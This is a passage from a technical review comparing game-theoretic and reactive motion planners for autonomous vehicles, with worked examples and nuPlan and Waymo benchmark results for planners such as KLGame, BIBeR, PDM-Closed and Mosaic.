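The team trained NashFormer on 487,000 Waymo scenes and tested it on 44,000 others, forecasting two cars' motion over eight seconds. The full method covered an average of 2.15 equilibria per scene, compared with 1.58 for the same network without game theory. Adding game theory raised the average error of the network's best guess only from 0.96 to 0.98 metres. MTR, the model NashFormer is based on, was more accurate, at 0.91 metres. NashFormer only predicts motion, so the tests do not show whether the extra outcomes would help a car drive.

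This method removes the need to label manoeuvres by hand, but it needs a rule for when two outcomes are different. Mean Shift compares trajectories whose end points are less than 10 metres apart on average. If two merging cars finish 8 metres apart in either order, swapping the order moves each end point by 8 metres, so the method could treat "ego goes first" and "other goes first" as one outcome. It also does not test whether a driver could gain by deviating alone, so its peaks are probable joint motions but may not be equilibria.

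Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, learn a distribution of trajectories instead of a set of equilibria. A generative network first learns a distribution of how each agent would move towards its goal, using individual trajectories without information about the other agents. This distribution has the same role as the reference in KLGame. A second network then learns how much to penalize conflict between two trajectories. To solve the game, the program draws a few hundred trajectories per agent and repeatedly lowers the weights of those that conflict with the other agents' likely trajectories.

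Sun and colleagues trained both networks in 18 minutes on 50 simulated trials in which five agents crossed a circle 8 metres wide. In tests, a robot using the learned model was one of the five agents, and iLQGames controlled the other four. The robot collided in 1 percent of trials, or 2 percent with noisy position measurements. A planner that knew every agent's true costs had no collisions, and one that used only the first network collided in 8 percent of trials. The learned model took 0.08 seconds per step, compared with 0.20 for iLQGames. They have yet to test the model on recorded human motion.

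This method also doesn't require listing the modes, because the sampled trajectories can include passes on both sides of a person. However, the robot follows the average of the resulting distribution, which can lead it straight toward the person, just as the averaged controls in MPOGames can.

### Learning the other driver's response

The remaining approach leaves the other driver's costs out of the calculation. In *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*, Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026) train a network $\mathcal{B}$ to predict the other driver's controls from that driver's starting state and the ego vehicle's whole planned trajectory. The planner then looks for a pair of plans in which $U^1$ is the ego vehicle's best plan with $U^2$ held fixed, and $U^2$ equals $\mathcal{B}(U^1)$.

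Holding $U^2$ fixed in the first condition makes the result a Nash equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, two agents start level, want to move 1 metre in opposite directions and prefer to end half a metre apart. The second agent's best response is $u^2 = (u^1-1)/2$, and the equilibrium is $u^1 = \tfrac13$, $u^2 = -\tfrac13$. If the first agent instead substituted this response into its own cost before minimising, the result would be the leader–follower solution, $u^1 = 0.4$ and $u^2 = -0.3$.

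Rabbani and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 starting positions in a simulated race between two cars on a curved track. They compared it with iterative best response and DGSQP (a solver for constrained games), both of which were given the two cars' cost functions.

Computing one plan from 1,200 starting positions

| Solver | Solved (%) | Median time (s) | Solved plans that broke the safety distance (%) |
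|---|---|---|---|
| DGSQP | 62 | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| Iterative best response | 88 | 0.24 | 8.4 |
| Learned response | 70 | 0.84 | 7.1 |

The learned method performed competitively while using less information, but it took 0.84 seconds to plan half a second of driving. In nearly all of the method's failures, the solver found no plan that satisfied both the constraints and the learned response.

The method still finds only one local equilibrium, so it does not replace a list of modes. The network also predicts only one response to each plan. If half the drivers in the training data accelerated at 1 m/s² in some situation and half braked at the same rate, a network trained to minimise squared error would predict a constant speed, which none of them chose.

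### Rare encounters

Ordinary traffic data contain few near-misses, so a learned forecast can be badly wrong in one. In KLGame's formula, the harm depends on the reference's standard deviation. Suppose a stopped car appears ahead and the game's answer is to brake at 6 m/s², while the reference predicts a constant speed because recorded drivers rarely brake hard. With $\lambda/q = 1$ and a standard deviation of 2 m/s², the compromise is to brake at 4.8 m/s². With a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², it is only 1.2 m/s². A wrong prediction with a narrow spread can therefore outweigh the collision penalty. In the Waymo test, the reference had a fixed spread around each manoeuvre, so that spread could not widen in unfamiliar situations. However, the penalty for a likely collision curves more steeply at close range, which gives the game's answer more weight.

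The game can also correct the forecast. In one Waymo scene, a car approached an intersection on the wrong side of the road. MTR's separate forecasts did not reliably keep the cars apart, while KLGame planned emergency manoeuvres for both cars and avoided a crash. The planner controlled every car in that scene, so the wrong-way car also followed KLGame's plan.

Lidard and colleagues leave open how to choose $\lambda$. Liu and colleagues use a variable weight that rises when cars are close together. This helps if the reference is reliable at close range, but too high a weight caused the crash in the KLGame race. Liu and colleagues build their reference from costs learned from demonstrations, so its quality in a near-miss depends on whether the demonstrations included any. The confidence factor in *Driving is a Game* adapts to each driver, but it compares only the game with the forecast, so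 when both are wrong it moves towards the one that is less wrong.

The direction of the divergence matters too. KLGame averages over the driver's own policy, so at any $\lambda$ above zero it forbids a manoeuvre that has zero probability under the reference, even if that manoeuvre is the only way to avoid a crash. *SPACeR* (2025) uses the same direction for *self-play*, in which a driving policy learns by practising against copies of itself. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) averages over the human policy instead. This penalises the learned policy heavily for ruling out something people do, but much less for adding a manoeuvre that is absent from the data.

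Rabbani and colleagues recommend wider safety margins and a check for situations unlike the training data, neither of which their own tests included.

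## Reactive planners and game-based planners on driving benchmarks

Reactive planners, which do not model how other drivers respond, are a strong baseline that game-based planners have to beat. They need only the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and they usually run fast. Because they make no guess about another driver's goals or choice of equilibrium, they cannot fail as Fisac and colleagues' planner did when it relied on a human to make room. They are also simple to test, because the same scene always leads to the same action and an engineer can trace a mistake to a particular rule.

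### The Intelligent Driver Model

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following formula that did as well as the game of Mehr and colleagues at predicting positions in recorded merges, dates from 2000. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce the kinds of traffic jam they had observed on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration to

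$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $s$ is the gap to the car ahead, and $\Delta v$ is the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap $s^*$ consists of a standstill distance $s_0$, the distance the car covers in time $T$, and an allowance for closing speed. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable braking rate, and $\delta$ is usually 4.

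Suppose $a = 1$ m/s², $b = 2$ m/s², $v_0 = 15$ m/s, $s_0 = 2$ m and $T = 1.5$ s. A car travelling at 10 m/s is 25 m behind a car travelling at 6 m/s. The desired gap is $2 + 15 + 14.1 = 31.1$ m, so the acceleration is $1 - 0.20 - 1.55 = -0.75$ m/s², which is gentle braking.

Now suppose the lane is empty until a car merges 10 metres ahead at 6 m/s. The follower's acceleration under the formula drops from 0.8 m/s² just before the merge to $-8.9$ m/s² just after it, which is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. The formula has no term for cars in the next lane, so the follower doesn't react to the merging car until it is in front.

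### A planner that scores simulated candidates

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a stronger planner, PDM-Closed, on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). It finds the centre line of the route on the map and predicts that every other road user will keep a constant velocity. It then generates 15 candidate trajectories by running the IDM with five target speeds, from 20 to 100 percent of the speed limit, at sideways offsets of $-1$, 0 and $+1$ metre from the centre line. It simulates how the car would follow each candidate over four seconds, scores the results for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If the best candidate would still lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

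They tested PDM-Closed on nuPlan, a simulator built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds and is scored from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort, speed and time to collision. If the ego vehicle causes a collision with another vehicle, the score normally drops to zero. Their test set, Val14, has 1,118 scenarios of 14 types. The plain IDM scored 76 to 77, while the best learned planner they tested scored 72 to 73. PDM-Closed scored 92 to 93 but took 91 milliseconds per plan, compared with 27 for the IDM. Removing even its crude constant-velocity forecast lowered its score to 86.

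PDM-Closed has an unfair advantage on nuPlan because its scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's own. But copying the metric does not fully explain why simple planners succeed there. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports a score of 90.0 on Val14 for a textbook lattice planner, which chooses from a regular grid of trajectories using its own costs.

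### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an *open-loop* test, a planner proposes a trajectory for a recorded scene but doesn't control the car, and the score measures how close the trajectory is to the human driver's. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner controls the car, so its small errors accumulate and it has to recover from them.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. Dauner and colleagues trained a small network using only the route's centre line and the ego vehicle's own motion, with no information about other cars. It had the best open-loop score in their study, 86, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed. In closed-loop driving it scored only 50 to 54, because its errors built up until the car left the road. A similar gap remains in recent work. *PlanWAM* (2026) reports an open-loop score of 90.9 on the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark, slightly above the human baseline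 of 90.3. The same planner completed 37 percent of the route in the hardest closed-loop scenes of another simulator, for which it had no specific training.

### Why the simulated traffic matters

Testing negotiation requires both closed-loop driving and other cars that respond realistically. In one of the two kinds of traffic nuPlan offers, every car replays its recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle enters a gap that a real driver would have widened, the replayed car does not make room, and a planner that correctly expected cooperation may be penalised for a collision.

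In the second kind, which nuPlan calls reactive, the IDM controls the other vehicles, which follow their lane centres and brake for whatever is directly ahead. A planner can therefore force its way in and rely on the vehicle behind to brake at 8.9 m/s², as in the example above. Dauner and colleagues describe replayed traffic as too aggressive and IDM traffic as too passive. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react in either mode. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, explains that their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

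Edging towards a lane to see whether the follower makes room is pointless in both kinds of traffic, since the follower does not react to the edging. If every IDM car also has the same parameters, there are no hidden intentions to infer. A planner that probes other drivers or keeps a belief over their intentions would use more computing time for little gain.

Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, replaced the IDM cars with SMART, a neural network trained on recorded traffic, and retested 13 planners. Over eight seconds, SMART cars strayed from the recorded motion by 0.75 metres on average, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM cars. Nearly every planner's overall score fell, and PDM-Closed lost 4 points on Val14. In lane changes and turns, though, many planners lost less or improved, because SMART cars respond to vehicles in neighbouring lanes.

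CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, outscored the rule-based PDM-Closed in light traffic but fell behind as traffic got heavier. In ten lane-change scenes at each traffic level, among cars controlled by SMART, CaRL scored 69, 49 and 29 in light, medium and heavy traffic, while PDM-Closed scored 62, 54 and 46. Rule-based planners tended to fail gracefully, for example by staying in their lane, which is an argument for reactive planning that average scores don't show.

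*nuPlan-R* (2025) uses a different learned traffic model and ranks the planners differently. The comparison below uses Test14-hard, which contains, for each scenario type, the 20 out of 100 scenarios on which PDM-Closed did worst. PlanTF is a learned planner that imitates human driving.

Scores on Test14-hard with three kinds of simulated traffic

| What controls the ego vehicle | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | nuPlan-R traffic |
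|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75 | 74 | 67 |
| PlanTF | 60 | 58 | 73 |
| Replay of the recorded human driver | 69 | 64 | 86 |

PlanTF scores 16 points below PDM-Closed in SMART traffic and 6 points above it in nuPlan-R traffic. The last row is a rough check on realism. A replayed human trajectory works only if the other cars do roughly what they did in the recording, so the nuPlan-R cars seem to stay closer to the recordings in these scenes. This does not prove that they would respond realistically to a car that drove differently.

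SMART traffic is also limited as a test of game-based planners. Hagedorn and colleagues had every car take its most likely next move to make the simulation repeatable, so the less likely moves that a hedging planner prepares for never occur.

### *Driving is a Game* on nuPlan

Distelzweig and colleagues tested their game-based planner, BIBeR (Bayesian Iterative Best Response), against these reactive planners. SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed that can change lanes, supplies 128 candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle, and a forecasting network supplies five for each other car. All of them are four seconds long. Only the trajectories' weights change, so the planner checks every pair for collisions and close passes once and stores the penalties. It then updates the cars' weights in turn for ten rounds.

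The ego vehicle always updates first, and a small example shows how much that can matter. Two identical drivers can each go or yield, and both options start out equally likely. Going earns 1 for progress but loses 1.5 if the other driver also goes, and yielding earns 0. If the other driver currently goes with probability $p$, each update multiplies the odds of going by

$$e^{\,1-1.5p}.$$

After ten rounds, the driver who updates first goes with probability 0.92 and the other with probability 0.26. Reversing the order swaps these probabilities. The update order therefore determines which equilibrium is reached, much as the starting guess does in iLQGames, and BIBeR's order favours the ego vehicle. When Distelzweig and colleagues updated the ego vehicle last, it adapted to the others like a planner that forecasts first, and performance dropped significantly. In traffic, BIBeR's main protection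 against a driver who refuses to yield is the confidence factor described earlier.

The lane-change scores below come from 30 scenes in interPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenarios built by hand from nuPlan recordings. SPDM is a reactive planner because it chooses its trajectory by assuming that other cars keep a constant velocity. It has nearly the same options as BIBeR. One version of BIBeR also uses that assumption to filter the ego vehicle's candidates beforehand.

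BIBeR and reactive planners in two kinds of simulated traffic

| Planner | Val14, IDM | Lane changes, IDM | Val14, SMART | Lane changes, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 61.6 | 89.1 | 54.1 |
| SPDM | 92.7 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 63.4 |
| BIBeR | 89.8 | 81.2 | 87.4 | 70.0 |
| BIBeR with filter | 92.8 | 84.5 | 89.6 | 66.0 |

In IDM traffic, SPDM gained 22 points over PDM-Closed by being able to change lanes, and the game added less than half a point. In SMART traffic, where the other cars respond across lanes, BIBeR beat SPDM by 6.6 points, the 11 percent improvement mentioned earlier. This gain came mainly from safety margins, as the time-to-collision score rose from 67 to 87 while progress fell slightly. On the routine scenes of Val14, the unfiltered game did a little worse than SPDM.

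This is the most direct evidence on nuPlan that game-based planning helps in interactive scenes, but it covers only 30 scenes. BIBeR also replaces SPDM's constant-velocity forecast with a learned one, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from the game rather than the better forecast. Performance dropped when the ego vehicle updated last, which suggests that the game contributes something.

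In another test relevant to the choice between equilibria, using a forecaster that predicted all the cars jointly lowered BIBeR's score on the full interPlan set from 55.6 to 49.4. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that a joint forecast already fixes who goes first, whereas separate forecasts let the planner choose. That freedom is useful in a simulator where the other cars are accommodating, but the joint forecast might work better with a human driver who has already decided to go first.

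Planning took 257 milliseconds with ten rounds and 183 with one, both too slow for nuPlan's ten updates a second. Distelzweig and colleagues expect a faster implementation to reach that rate. Using fewer rounds would also save time, and on a set of ordinary scenarios it lowered the score only slightly, from 90.9 with ten rounds to 89.9 with one.

### Level-k reasoning and trajectory entropy

GameFormer, an earlier game-based planner, uses *level-k* reasoning instead of looking for an equilibrium, in which each driver responds to what the other will actually do. A level-0 driver acts without considering how others will respond. A level-1 driver responds to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver to level-1 drivers, and so on up to a fixed level. In the worked merge example without the option of easing off, if both level-0 drivers go, both level-1 drivers yield and both level-2 drivers go. The choices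 keep alternating, so adding levels never settles who goes first.

GameFormer avoids this simple flip-flop because it works with several weighted trajectories per car. Each layer of its network predicts a car's trajectories from the other cars' trajectories in the previous layer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy*, argue that cars in easy situations do not need every layer, and that continuing to revise their predictions adds noise. They measure how unsettled a car's predictions are by

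$$E = \sum_t \frac{\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\,\lVert p_i^t - p_j^t\rVert^2}{\sum_j c_j\, l_j^t},$$

where $p_i^t$ is the car's position at time $t$ on trajectory $i$, $c_i$ is the network's confidence in that trajectory, and $l_j^t$ measures how far trajectory $j$ moves in one time step, which corrects for speed. If $E$ falls below a threshold, a gate freezes that car's predictions for all the remaining layers.

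Trajectory entropy is a measurement of a network's output that the planner uses to decide where to allocate computation. It differs from the entropy of a maximum-entropy game, which is part of each driver's objective. If a policy has two narrow, equally likely peaks, its entropy is the same whether they are 2 or 8 metres apart. Trajectory entropy grows with the square of the distance, so at the same speed it would be 16 times as large when the peaks are 8 metres apart.

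The gate cut GameFormer's computing time from 38 to 29 milliseconds. In IDM traffic, the score rose from 79.3 to 92.4 on ordinary scenarios and from 68.8 to 77.9 on Test14-hard. The 77.9 matches the best of six threshold settings that Zhang and colleagues tried on Test14-hard itself, so it slightly overstates the improvement, but the other five settings also beat 68.8, scoring between 75.6 and 77.2. Zhang and colleagues also chose the final trajectory with a scoring method from PDM-Closed, which may account for part of the result.

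### The leading planners in 2026

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) has the highest Val14 scores among these studies, 95.6 with replayed traffic and 94.2 with IDM traffic. It runs PDM-Closed alongside FlowDrive*, a learned planner with rule-based post-processing. At every step, it rejects any trajectory that would cause a collision if the other cars kept a constant velocity, then follows the highest-scoring one left. If it rejects both planners' trajectories, the car brakes hard. Mosaic does not model how other drivers would respond to the ego vehicle's plan.

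A game-based planner has little room to improve on this. Mosaic had 16 at-fault collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and Le Large and colleagues examined each one. Ten came from unavoidable flaws in the benchmark, such as scenarios that began with a crash under way, and two were actually the other car's fault. Only four came from the constant-velocity forecast or from noise in the recorded data.

Scores in IDM traffic

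| Planner | Approach | Val14 | Test14-hard | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 | 41.9 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93 | 85 | – |
| BIBeR with filter | Game and learned forecast | 92.8 | 83.0 | 60.1 |
| GRID-Planner | Learned | 82.6 | 71.2 | – |
| Mosaic | Rules and learned planner | 94.2 | – | 54.1 |

The CaRL figures come from Hagedorn and colleagues, who also found that CaRL scored highest on both Val14 and Test14-hard in SMART traffic. *CaRL* (2025) describes training on 500 million samples inside the nuPlan simulator, so the planner learned from the results of its own actions instead of only imitating recordings. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports the best results among purely learned planners on five of six nuPlan settings, but in IDM traffic it scores below PDM-Closed on both test sets in the table. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) averages 85.6 over the same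 six settings, about one point more than PDM-Closed.

BIBeR's lead over Mosaic on interPlan is consistent with the idea that game-based planning helps most in unusual, crowded scenes, but it is weak evidence because BIBeR's candidates include lane changes that PDM-Closed cannot make. Test14-hard is also biased. It consists of scenarios on which one particular planner did badly, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out that scenarios selected this way are not a representative sample of difficult traffic.

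None of these studies includes MPOGames or a contingency game, and there appears to be no direct comparison of either method with PDM-Closed or its successors. Published tests of MPOGames and contingency games used a few agents with known cost functions, whereas a nuPlan scene can contain dozens of road users without specified cost functions. A fair comparison would also need simulated drivers who sometimes make the less likely choice and who respond to the ego vehicle before it enters their lane.

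The scores also come from a simulator that gives every planner a detailed map and the recorded positions of all road users. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that a real car may have neither. In 2023 they noted that other teams had already driven learned planners on real roads, but that deploying rule-based ones remained a significant challenge. None of the scores comes from a commercial robotaxi, so they can't be used to tell how robotaxis plan for interaction.
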